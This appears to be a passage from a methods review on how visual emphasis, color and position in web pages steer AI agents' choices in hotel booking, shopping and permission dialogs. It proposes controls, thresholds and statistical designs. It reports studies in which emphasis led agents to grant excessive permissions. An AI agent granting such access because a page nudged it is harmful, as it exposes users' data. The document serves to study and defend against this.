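Presentation often carries information, which is the main objection to calling any of this a flaw. Designers highlight safe or popular options, and shops put good products near the top. An agent that knows this could reasonably use a highlight as a hint when it has little other information.

Large shifts between equal options are especially weak evidence of bad judgment. Suppose an agent believes that designers highlight the better of two hotels 51% of the time. If the hotels look equal otherwise, it does best by choosing the highlighted one every time. Highlighting a hotel could then rationally raise the agent's rate of choosing it from 50% to 100%, even though the highlight gives almost no information about which hotel is better.

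Some agents seem to consider what a cue means. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6% of the price of a coffee machine, but "Recommended by audio experts" only 1.9%. These cues are written claims, though, and a background color gives an agent much less to evaluate.

Whether an agent benefits from following visual emphasis depends on how often designers emphasize the right option. In Wang and colleagues' permission dialogs, emphasizing the excessive permission lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate of correct choices twice as much as emphasizing the minimum raised it. By a rough estimate, the model's response to emphasis would therefore help on balance only if designers emphasized the minimum more than two thirds of the time. The corresponding thresholds are 80% for GPT-6 Luna and 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A company that profits from extra data has little reason to emphasize the minimum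 that often.

Researchers can test the objection by varying how well the cue predicts quality. They could first show an agent a series of hotel pages along with how good each hotel turned out to be. Orange would mark the better hotel 80% of the time in one series and 50% in another. An agent that uses color as evidence of quality should follow orange more often after the first series. If the agent follows orange equally often after both, the explanation that it treats color as a hint looks weak.

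They could also tell the agent that the site assigns colors by coin flip. The instruction to ignore position didn't tell the models that the order was random. Telling agents how far to trust a cue can make a big difference. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their influence.

The most convincing evidence would come from agents choosing a highlighted option that is plainly worse. If a page offers the same room on the same terms for $140 and $160, the highlight can't be a sign of a hidden advantage, so an agent that books the $160 offer because it is highlighted has made a mistake. The permission dialogs come close to this case, since emphasis on the excessive option still caused errors when the prompt asked for the minimum permission.

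Similarly, in Cherep and colleagues' basket game, models sometimes received a written suggestion of a worse basket after they had picked one, and some models switched to it.

### Thresholds for purchases and permissions

No study establishes how large an effect must be to matter. The thresholds below are judgments, and someone with different priorities could reasonably choose others.

| | Purchase: price equivalent of the cue | Permission: rise in excessive grants |
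|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Below 3% | Below 1 percentage point |
| Moderate | 3% to 10% | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Serious | Above 10% | Above 5 points, or any clear rise for payments, passwords or lasting access |

On a $140 room, 3% is about $4, which many travelers wouldn't spend time trying to save. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also treats 3% as the practical limit of its measurements. Above 10%, a cue could cancel much of what a user gains by having an agent compare prices, and sellers would have a strong incentive to exploit it. Both thresholds should be lower for expensive purchases, since 3% of a $30,000 car is $900.

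By this standard, being first in a text list has a negligible effect on GPT-4o and a serious effect on GPT-4o mini. Being in the top row of the shopping grid has a serious effect on all three models under the standard prompt, although this is less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash because of the weaknesses in those estimates.

Permissions need stricter limits because an excessive grant is an error in itself, and the user may not notice it or be able to undo it. Small risks also add up over many dialogs. If a cue adds 1 percentage point to the risk each time, an agent that handles 100 such dialogs has a 63% chance of at least one extra excessive grant. At 5 points, the chance is about the same after 20 dialogs. Odds ratios are less useful here, since tripling a risk of 1 in 10,000 matters much less than tripling a risk of 1 in 10.

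The drops of 24 to 52 points in the permission experiment are serious by any reasonable version of these limits. Showing that an effect is negligible would be much harder, because a test with 50 pages can't reliably detect a change of 1 point.

People also disagree about which permissions are excessive. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of how phone agents handle permission pop-ups, three experts independently judged 24 scenarios. Pairs of experts agreed 95.8% of the time on whether to allow access, but only 75% on finer distinctions. One unclear case was an agent looking up a contact. It doesn't need phone access for the lookup, but having it is convenient if the user then wants to call. A rise of a few points in excessive grants could come entirely from cases like this, so the permission thresholds make most sense for grants that nearly everyone would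 call excessive.

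## Which controls would make a claim of steering credible?

A study could find a shift above these thresholds and still misidentify its cause. A hotel with an orange card might gain bookings because it came first on the page, because the agent clicked it by accident, or because the white version did badly by chance. The experiment described here tests whether an orange card makes screenshot-based agents more likely to book a hotel. Each control prevents a particular false conclusion.

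### The basic pages

A user asks an agent to book a room at one of three hotels listed on a page. The hotels have the same price, rating and distance from the station. All three fit in one screenshot, so the agent can't overlook one by failing to scroll. On most versions of the page, one hotel's card is colored and the other two are white.

The first control is a small pilot in which every hotel card is white. If an agent always books the first hotel, as happened in the photo test in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, researchers need a different layout, or they might wrongly conclude that color has no effect.

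Three hotels can appear in six orders, and any of them can have the orange card, so each page has 18 versions. Every agent sees all 18 equally often. If the orange card always belonged to the Alder, researchers might conclude that orange attracts bookings in general, when orange only goes well with the Alder's sunset photo. If the orange card always came first, they could miss that orange works only at the top of a page. The study by Yu and colleagues had both limitations, since each page had a single restyled item in first place.

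Researchers should also randomize the order of the runs. If they tested white cards on Monday and orange cards on Friday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday could look like an effect of color.

### Which colors?

An orange card differs from a white one in hue, lightness and vividness at once. Researchers who tested only a vivid orange might credit the hue with a gain that any conspicuous color would produce. These seven backgrounds help separate the three properties:

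| Background | Contrast with white page | Vividness | Contrast with black text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid orange #ff9800 | 2.2 | 83 | 9.7 |
| Muted orange #dea56f | 2.2 | 39 | 9.7 |
| Blue #64b8f6 | 2.2 | 39 | 9.7 |
| Green #87be81 | 2.2 | 39 | 9.7 |
| Gray #b0b0b0 | 2.2 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Pale orange #fcc088 | 1.6 | 39 | 13.0 |
| Dark orange #b5814c | 3.4 | 39 | 6.2 |

Vividness here is chroma in CIELAB, a standard color space in which gray has a chroma of 0. The muted orange, the blue and the green have the same contrast and vividness, so a difference in bookings among them would suggest that hue affects the agents' choices. Comparing the vivid orange, muted orange and gray tests the effect of vividness, and comparing the pale, muted and dark oranges tests the effect of contrast with the page.

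A test of hue has to match the colors in vividness as well as contrast. An ordinary screen can't show a blue that is both as light and as vivid as #ff9800, so this test has to use a duller orange. The test of contrast uses a dark orange that most people would call brown, so any meaning an agent attaches to orange might not carry over to it.

Black text is equally readable on colors that have equal contrast against the page, at least by the usual contrast measure. Its readability varies among the pale, muted and dark oranges. All three stay above the accessibility minimum of 4.5 to 1, but a drop in bookings for the darkest could still occur because its text is harder to read.

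To show that hue matters, researchers have to compare orange with blue directly. Suppose orange gains 5 points (p = 0.005) and blue gains 3 (p = 0.09). Only the orange result is statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between the colors could easily be chance if its standard error is about 1.8 points.

### Did the color cause the change?

A sham version changes the page's code without changing its appearance. In this experiment, the editing program sets the background of one hotel's card to white, which it already was, so a screenshot-based agent can't see any difference. If that hotel still gains bookings over hotels on the untouched page, the cause must be chance or a fault in the test software. Without a sham version, researchers might report such a gain as an effect of color.

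*A Cue's Hidden Price* includes similar checks in text. Presenting a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as 9.6 out of 10 had the same effect on GPT-4o's choices as a 0.0% change in price. Restating 25% as "1 in 4" also had no effect. These results make the larger effects measured for other wordings easier to trust.

The sham version is a better baseline than the untouched page because it has been edited by the same program as the color versions. All seven colors share this baseline, so an unlucky set of sham runs would distort every result. For a fixed total number of runs, it is most efficient to run the sham version about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as often as each color.

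Another control makes all three hotel cards vivid orange, so no card stands out by color. Bookings should then split among the hotels as they do when all the cards are white. If the first hotel's share rises from 40% to 60%, the color may be making the page harder to read and the agent more dependent on position. Researchers who saw only pages with one orange card might mistake this disruption for a preference. A page with one white card among orange ones tests whether the card that stands out gains bookings even when it is the plain one.

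A text-based agent does the same task using only the accessibility tree, which contains no colors. Orange should not affect this agent's choices. If it still books the orange hotel more often, the versions of the interface must differ in something besides color, such as a missing price or an altered label.

The two agents should otherwise be as similar as possible, or researchers might mistake a difference in software for a difference in perception. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), for example, compares six ways of showing web pages to agents. It changes only the form of the page and keeps the surrounding software, prompt budget and available actions the same.

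### Can the agent read the page and click what it means to?

In separate runs, the researchers ask the same model to copy each hotel's name, price and rating from the screenshot. If it makes more mistakes on dark orange than on white, a fall in bookings could come from misreading the text, so it doesn't show that the agent avoids the color itself. Ide and colleagues used a simpler check. Each model read single words, with full credit for an exact answer and half credit for a partial match. A test with whole hotel cards would be closer to the agent's task.

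Allouah and colleagues checked comprehension by asking agents to buy a product of a given brand or color, or within a budget. They repeated each task 50 times per product category. The newest models made almost no mistakes, so they could evidently find that information on the page.

The researchers also need to know which hotel the agent meant to book. The agent should name its choice before it clicks, and the site should record the hotel on the confirmation page. If the agent names the Birch but books the Alder, the click was probably a mistake. Without this check, a colored or enlarged card could seem persuasive when it was only easier to hit.

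In their grocery experiment, Halimeh and colleagues counted only the selections that agents confirmed on a summary page. Wang and colleagues compared agents' actions with the permissions that their test site recorded. Either method is more reliable than checking whether a click landed inside a box. Researchers should keep stray clicks in the main results and also count them separately, because dropping them afterward could remove more runs from one version of the interface than from another.

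### People on the same pages

A human comparison group shows whether a weakness is specific to agents or shared by people. Halimeh and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment on people and found that their agents responded more strongly to nudges than those people had. But the people had used the experiment's store in German, while the agents used an English translation, so some of the difference could come from the materials or the setting.

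In the hotel experiment, people would get the same screenshots and request as the agents. Each person should see only about six pages, since someone who has seen 50 pages with one colored card will probably guess the purpose. At six pages each, matching the 1,980 runs per color calculated below would take 330 people per color. To limit the cost, the researchers could test only vivid orange and the sham version on people.

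People who click carelessly would make the effect of color and layout on humans look too small. A few pages, shown to both people and agents, should therefore offer the same room at two very different prices, with no other difference. If people often choose the more expensive offer, their weak response to color is poor evidence of how they shop.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose one run in ten ends without a booking. The remaining 90% divide among three hotels, so each has an average booking rate of 30%. To detect a change from a rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, each version needs about

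$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

runs. Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 30% to 35%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times0.70+0.35\times0.65)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}375$$

Detecting a rise to 40% would take only about 355 runs per version, because doubling the effect cuts the required number by nearly three quarters. Yu and colleagues used 50 runs per version of each page, which would usually be too few to detect either rise on a single page.

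The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs on one page are not independent evidence about hotel pages in general. Orange might add 15 points on a page with dull photos and subtract 5 on a page where the site's logo is also orange. If the effect varies across $J$ pages with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each version gets $m$ runs per page, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

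$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{Jm}}$$

Extra runs on the same pages shrink only the second term. With $\tau$ at 10 points and a rise from 30% to 35%, three designs with the same number of runs differ greatly in precision:

| Pages | Runs per color on each page | Total runs per color | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 396 | 1,980 | ±13 points |
| 22 | 90 | 1,980 | ±5.4 points |
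| 110 | 18 | 1,980 | ±3.5 points |

The 110-page design uses each of a page's 18 versions once per color. It has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise.

The full experiment would take about 23,000 runs per screenshot-based agent to cover seven colors, the enlarged sham group, the all-orange page and the page with one white card. That is a large number, but Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with about 400,000 model requests.

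### Repeated answers and multilevel models

Repeated runs add even less at temperature zero, the low-randomness setting that Wang and colleagues used. If the agent gives the same answer on all three runs of a page, those runs count as one answer. Randomness can also be low at higher temperatures. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had three small open models rate statements at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 and found that their responses to identical prompts were effectively deterministic.

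Even when the answers vary, they all come from the same model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting repeated answers as if they came from different people makes the sample look larger than it is and gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers ignore that other materials or samples could have given different results.

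A multilevel model deals with this by estimating how much pages differ. For run $k$ on page $j$, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{jk}}{1-p_{jk}} = \alpha + a_j + (\beta+b_j)\,\text{orange}_{jk}$$

- $p_{jk}$ is the chance that the agent books the hotel with the edited card.
- $\text{orange}_{jk}$ is 1 if that card is orange and 0 if it has the sham edit.
- $\alpha$ is the typical log-odds with the sham edit, and $a_j$ is page $j$'s difference from it.
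- $\beta$ is the typical effect of orange, and $b_j$ is how far its effect on page $j$ differs.

The term $b_j$ is essential because a model in which only the starting rate varies assumes that orange has the same effect on every page. Many runs on a few pages can then produce a misleadingly precise estimate. The estimated spread of $b_j$ also shows how often a designer could expect orange to backfire.

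Halimeh and colleagues used a multilevel model that accounts for each agent making six choices. But all 21,600 choices involved the same six pairs of products, and the model has no term for how the nudges' effects differ between pairs, so its narrow intervals describe those six pairs better than groceries in general. Cherep and colleagues used 50 product pairs in each experiment and calculated standard errors that allow for similar results within a product category or for the same nudge text.

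The problem with pages also applies to models. Four agents are too few to estimate how the effect varies among all agents, so a study should report each agent's results separately.

### Many comparisons and a plan made in advance

The main test compares vivid orange with the sham version. If the researchers made ten independent comparisons in all and color had no effect, they would still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one result with p below 0.05.

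Under Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.05/10, or 0.005, to count as significant. The next smallest must be below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. Planning for the 0.005 threshold would raise the runs needed per version from 1,375 to about 2,330. A researcher who names vivid orange in advance as the only main test can keep the 5% threshold for it and apply the correction to the rest.

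The plan also needs to specify the direction of each test. Yu and colleagues used one-sided tests at the 5% level and marked variants as significant whether they raised or lowered clicks. If they chose each test's direction based on the data, a variant with no effect had about a 10% chance of appearing significant, before accounting for the number of variants.

Researchers can commit to such choices in advance by preregistering them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on agents especially need preregistration, because trying another prompt takes seconds and leaves no trace in the final paper. To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, a bias in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate toward it. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the test, varying the model family, the prompt, the question, the treatment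 of outliers and other factors. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof of a general bias.

For the hotel experiment, the preregistration would list the exact models, prompts, pages and color codes. It would also define a valid booking and fix the number of runs, so that the researchers couldn't stop as soon as orange was ahead. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Readers should know if they tried 15 prompts and kept the one where orange did best.

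### Showing that color has no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that color has no effect. With only 50 runs per version, even a measured difference of zero could be compatible with a large effect.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a shift of less than 3 points is negligible. They can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −3 and +3. An interval from −1 to +2 would meet this standard, while one from −4 to +5 would be inconclusive. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one against each limit.

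Showing that a cue's effect is smaller than a set limit takes more data than detecting a moderate effect. With a booking rate of 30% and a true effect of zero, 80% power requires about 4,000 independent runs per version for a limit of 3 percentage points, or about 1,440 for a limit of 5. The test needs more runs if the effect varies between pages.

Researchers could apply the same test to the price premium that cancels the effect of the color orange, and claim equivalence if the interval excludes premiums that would matter to the user. They should also report how much the effect varies between pages, since gains on some pages can cancel losses on others in the average.

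### Testing the winner again

Researchers often try many designs and then highlight the best one, which makes its effect look larger than it is. Suppose 48 restylings of an item have no effect, and an agent sees each of them 50 times on one page. If the true click rate is 30%, the most-clicked restyling would reach about 44% on average by chance.

Correcting the p-values doesn't fix this exaggerated estimate. The researchers need to choose the strongest color on one set of pages, then measure its effect with new runs on different pages. They should report only the second estimate as the color's effect. Rerunning the same pages would remove the luck in the agent's sampled answers, but the estimate could still be too high because those pages happened to suit the color.

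Another control is to preregister the experiment and then run it on the first eligible model released afterward, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes. Researchers can't tune their prompts to a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan has to define "eligible" precisely, for example by model family, price and a maximum rate of invalid answers, or the researchers could still pick a convenient model.

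One test of the idea used 20 models, 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and two tasks known to have no true effect. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food logs.

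Changing the model may explain little of the figure for food logs. The test used 100 pairs of logs and counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Random answers would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on a second try even without a change of model. The protocol would still filter them out, but retesting the same model on fresh data might do so too.

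If a preference for orange doesn't replicate on a newer model, the effect may still have been real for the old one. The researchers should therefore run both models on the new pages. If only the old model favors orange, the effect was real but didn't carry over to the new version. If neither does, the first result was probably chance or specific to the original pages.

This comparison is possible only while the old model remains available. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends recording the exact model version, settings and dates, and preserving the data, since providers can change or retire models without notice. Screenshots and full logs would let others recheck the original analysis even after the model is gone.

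### How the main studies compare

The table shows which of these controls each of six studies used. A dash means a control doesn't apply, usually because the study didn't test color or styling. A missing control is a reason not to use a study as evidence about color, but it isn't necessarily a flaw in the study's own argument, because the studies had different aims.

The permission experiment by Wang and colleagues has the strongest controls among the tests of visual emphasis on acting agents, but it doesn't separate color from other styling. None of the six studies matched hues for contrast, colored every option, or mentions a preregistration in its methods section, though Halimeh and colleagues label their findings on model size as exploratory. Cherep and colleagues tested people on only one of their three sets of products.

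| Control | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Halimeh and colleagues | Allouah and colleagues | Cherep and colleagues | Ide and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cue tested | Color, size, position | Emphasis, preselection | Preselection, claims | Position, badges | Order, claims | Colored words |
| Each option gets the cue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positions varied | Target only | Same across conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Long passages only |
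| Hues matched for contrast | No | No | – | – | – | No |
| Sham restyling | Partly | No | – | – | – | No |
| Every option colored | No | No | – | – | – | No |
| Text-only comparison | No | As a safeguard | No | Yes | – | No |
| Check on reading or actions | Click location | Recorded permissions | Confirmed choices | Tasks with a right answer | Item in cart | Single-word reading |
| People on the same materials | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
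| Different materials | 5 pages | 50 layouts in 5 scenarios | 6 product pairs | 8 product sets | 50 pairs per experiment | 100 short sentences |
| Allowance for related runs | None reported | None reported | By agent | None reported | By nudge text and category | None reported |
| Repeated on a later version | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
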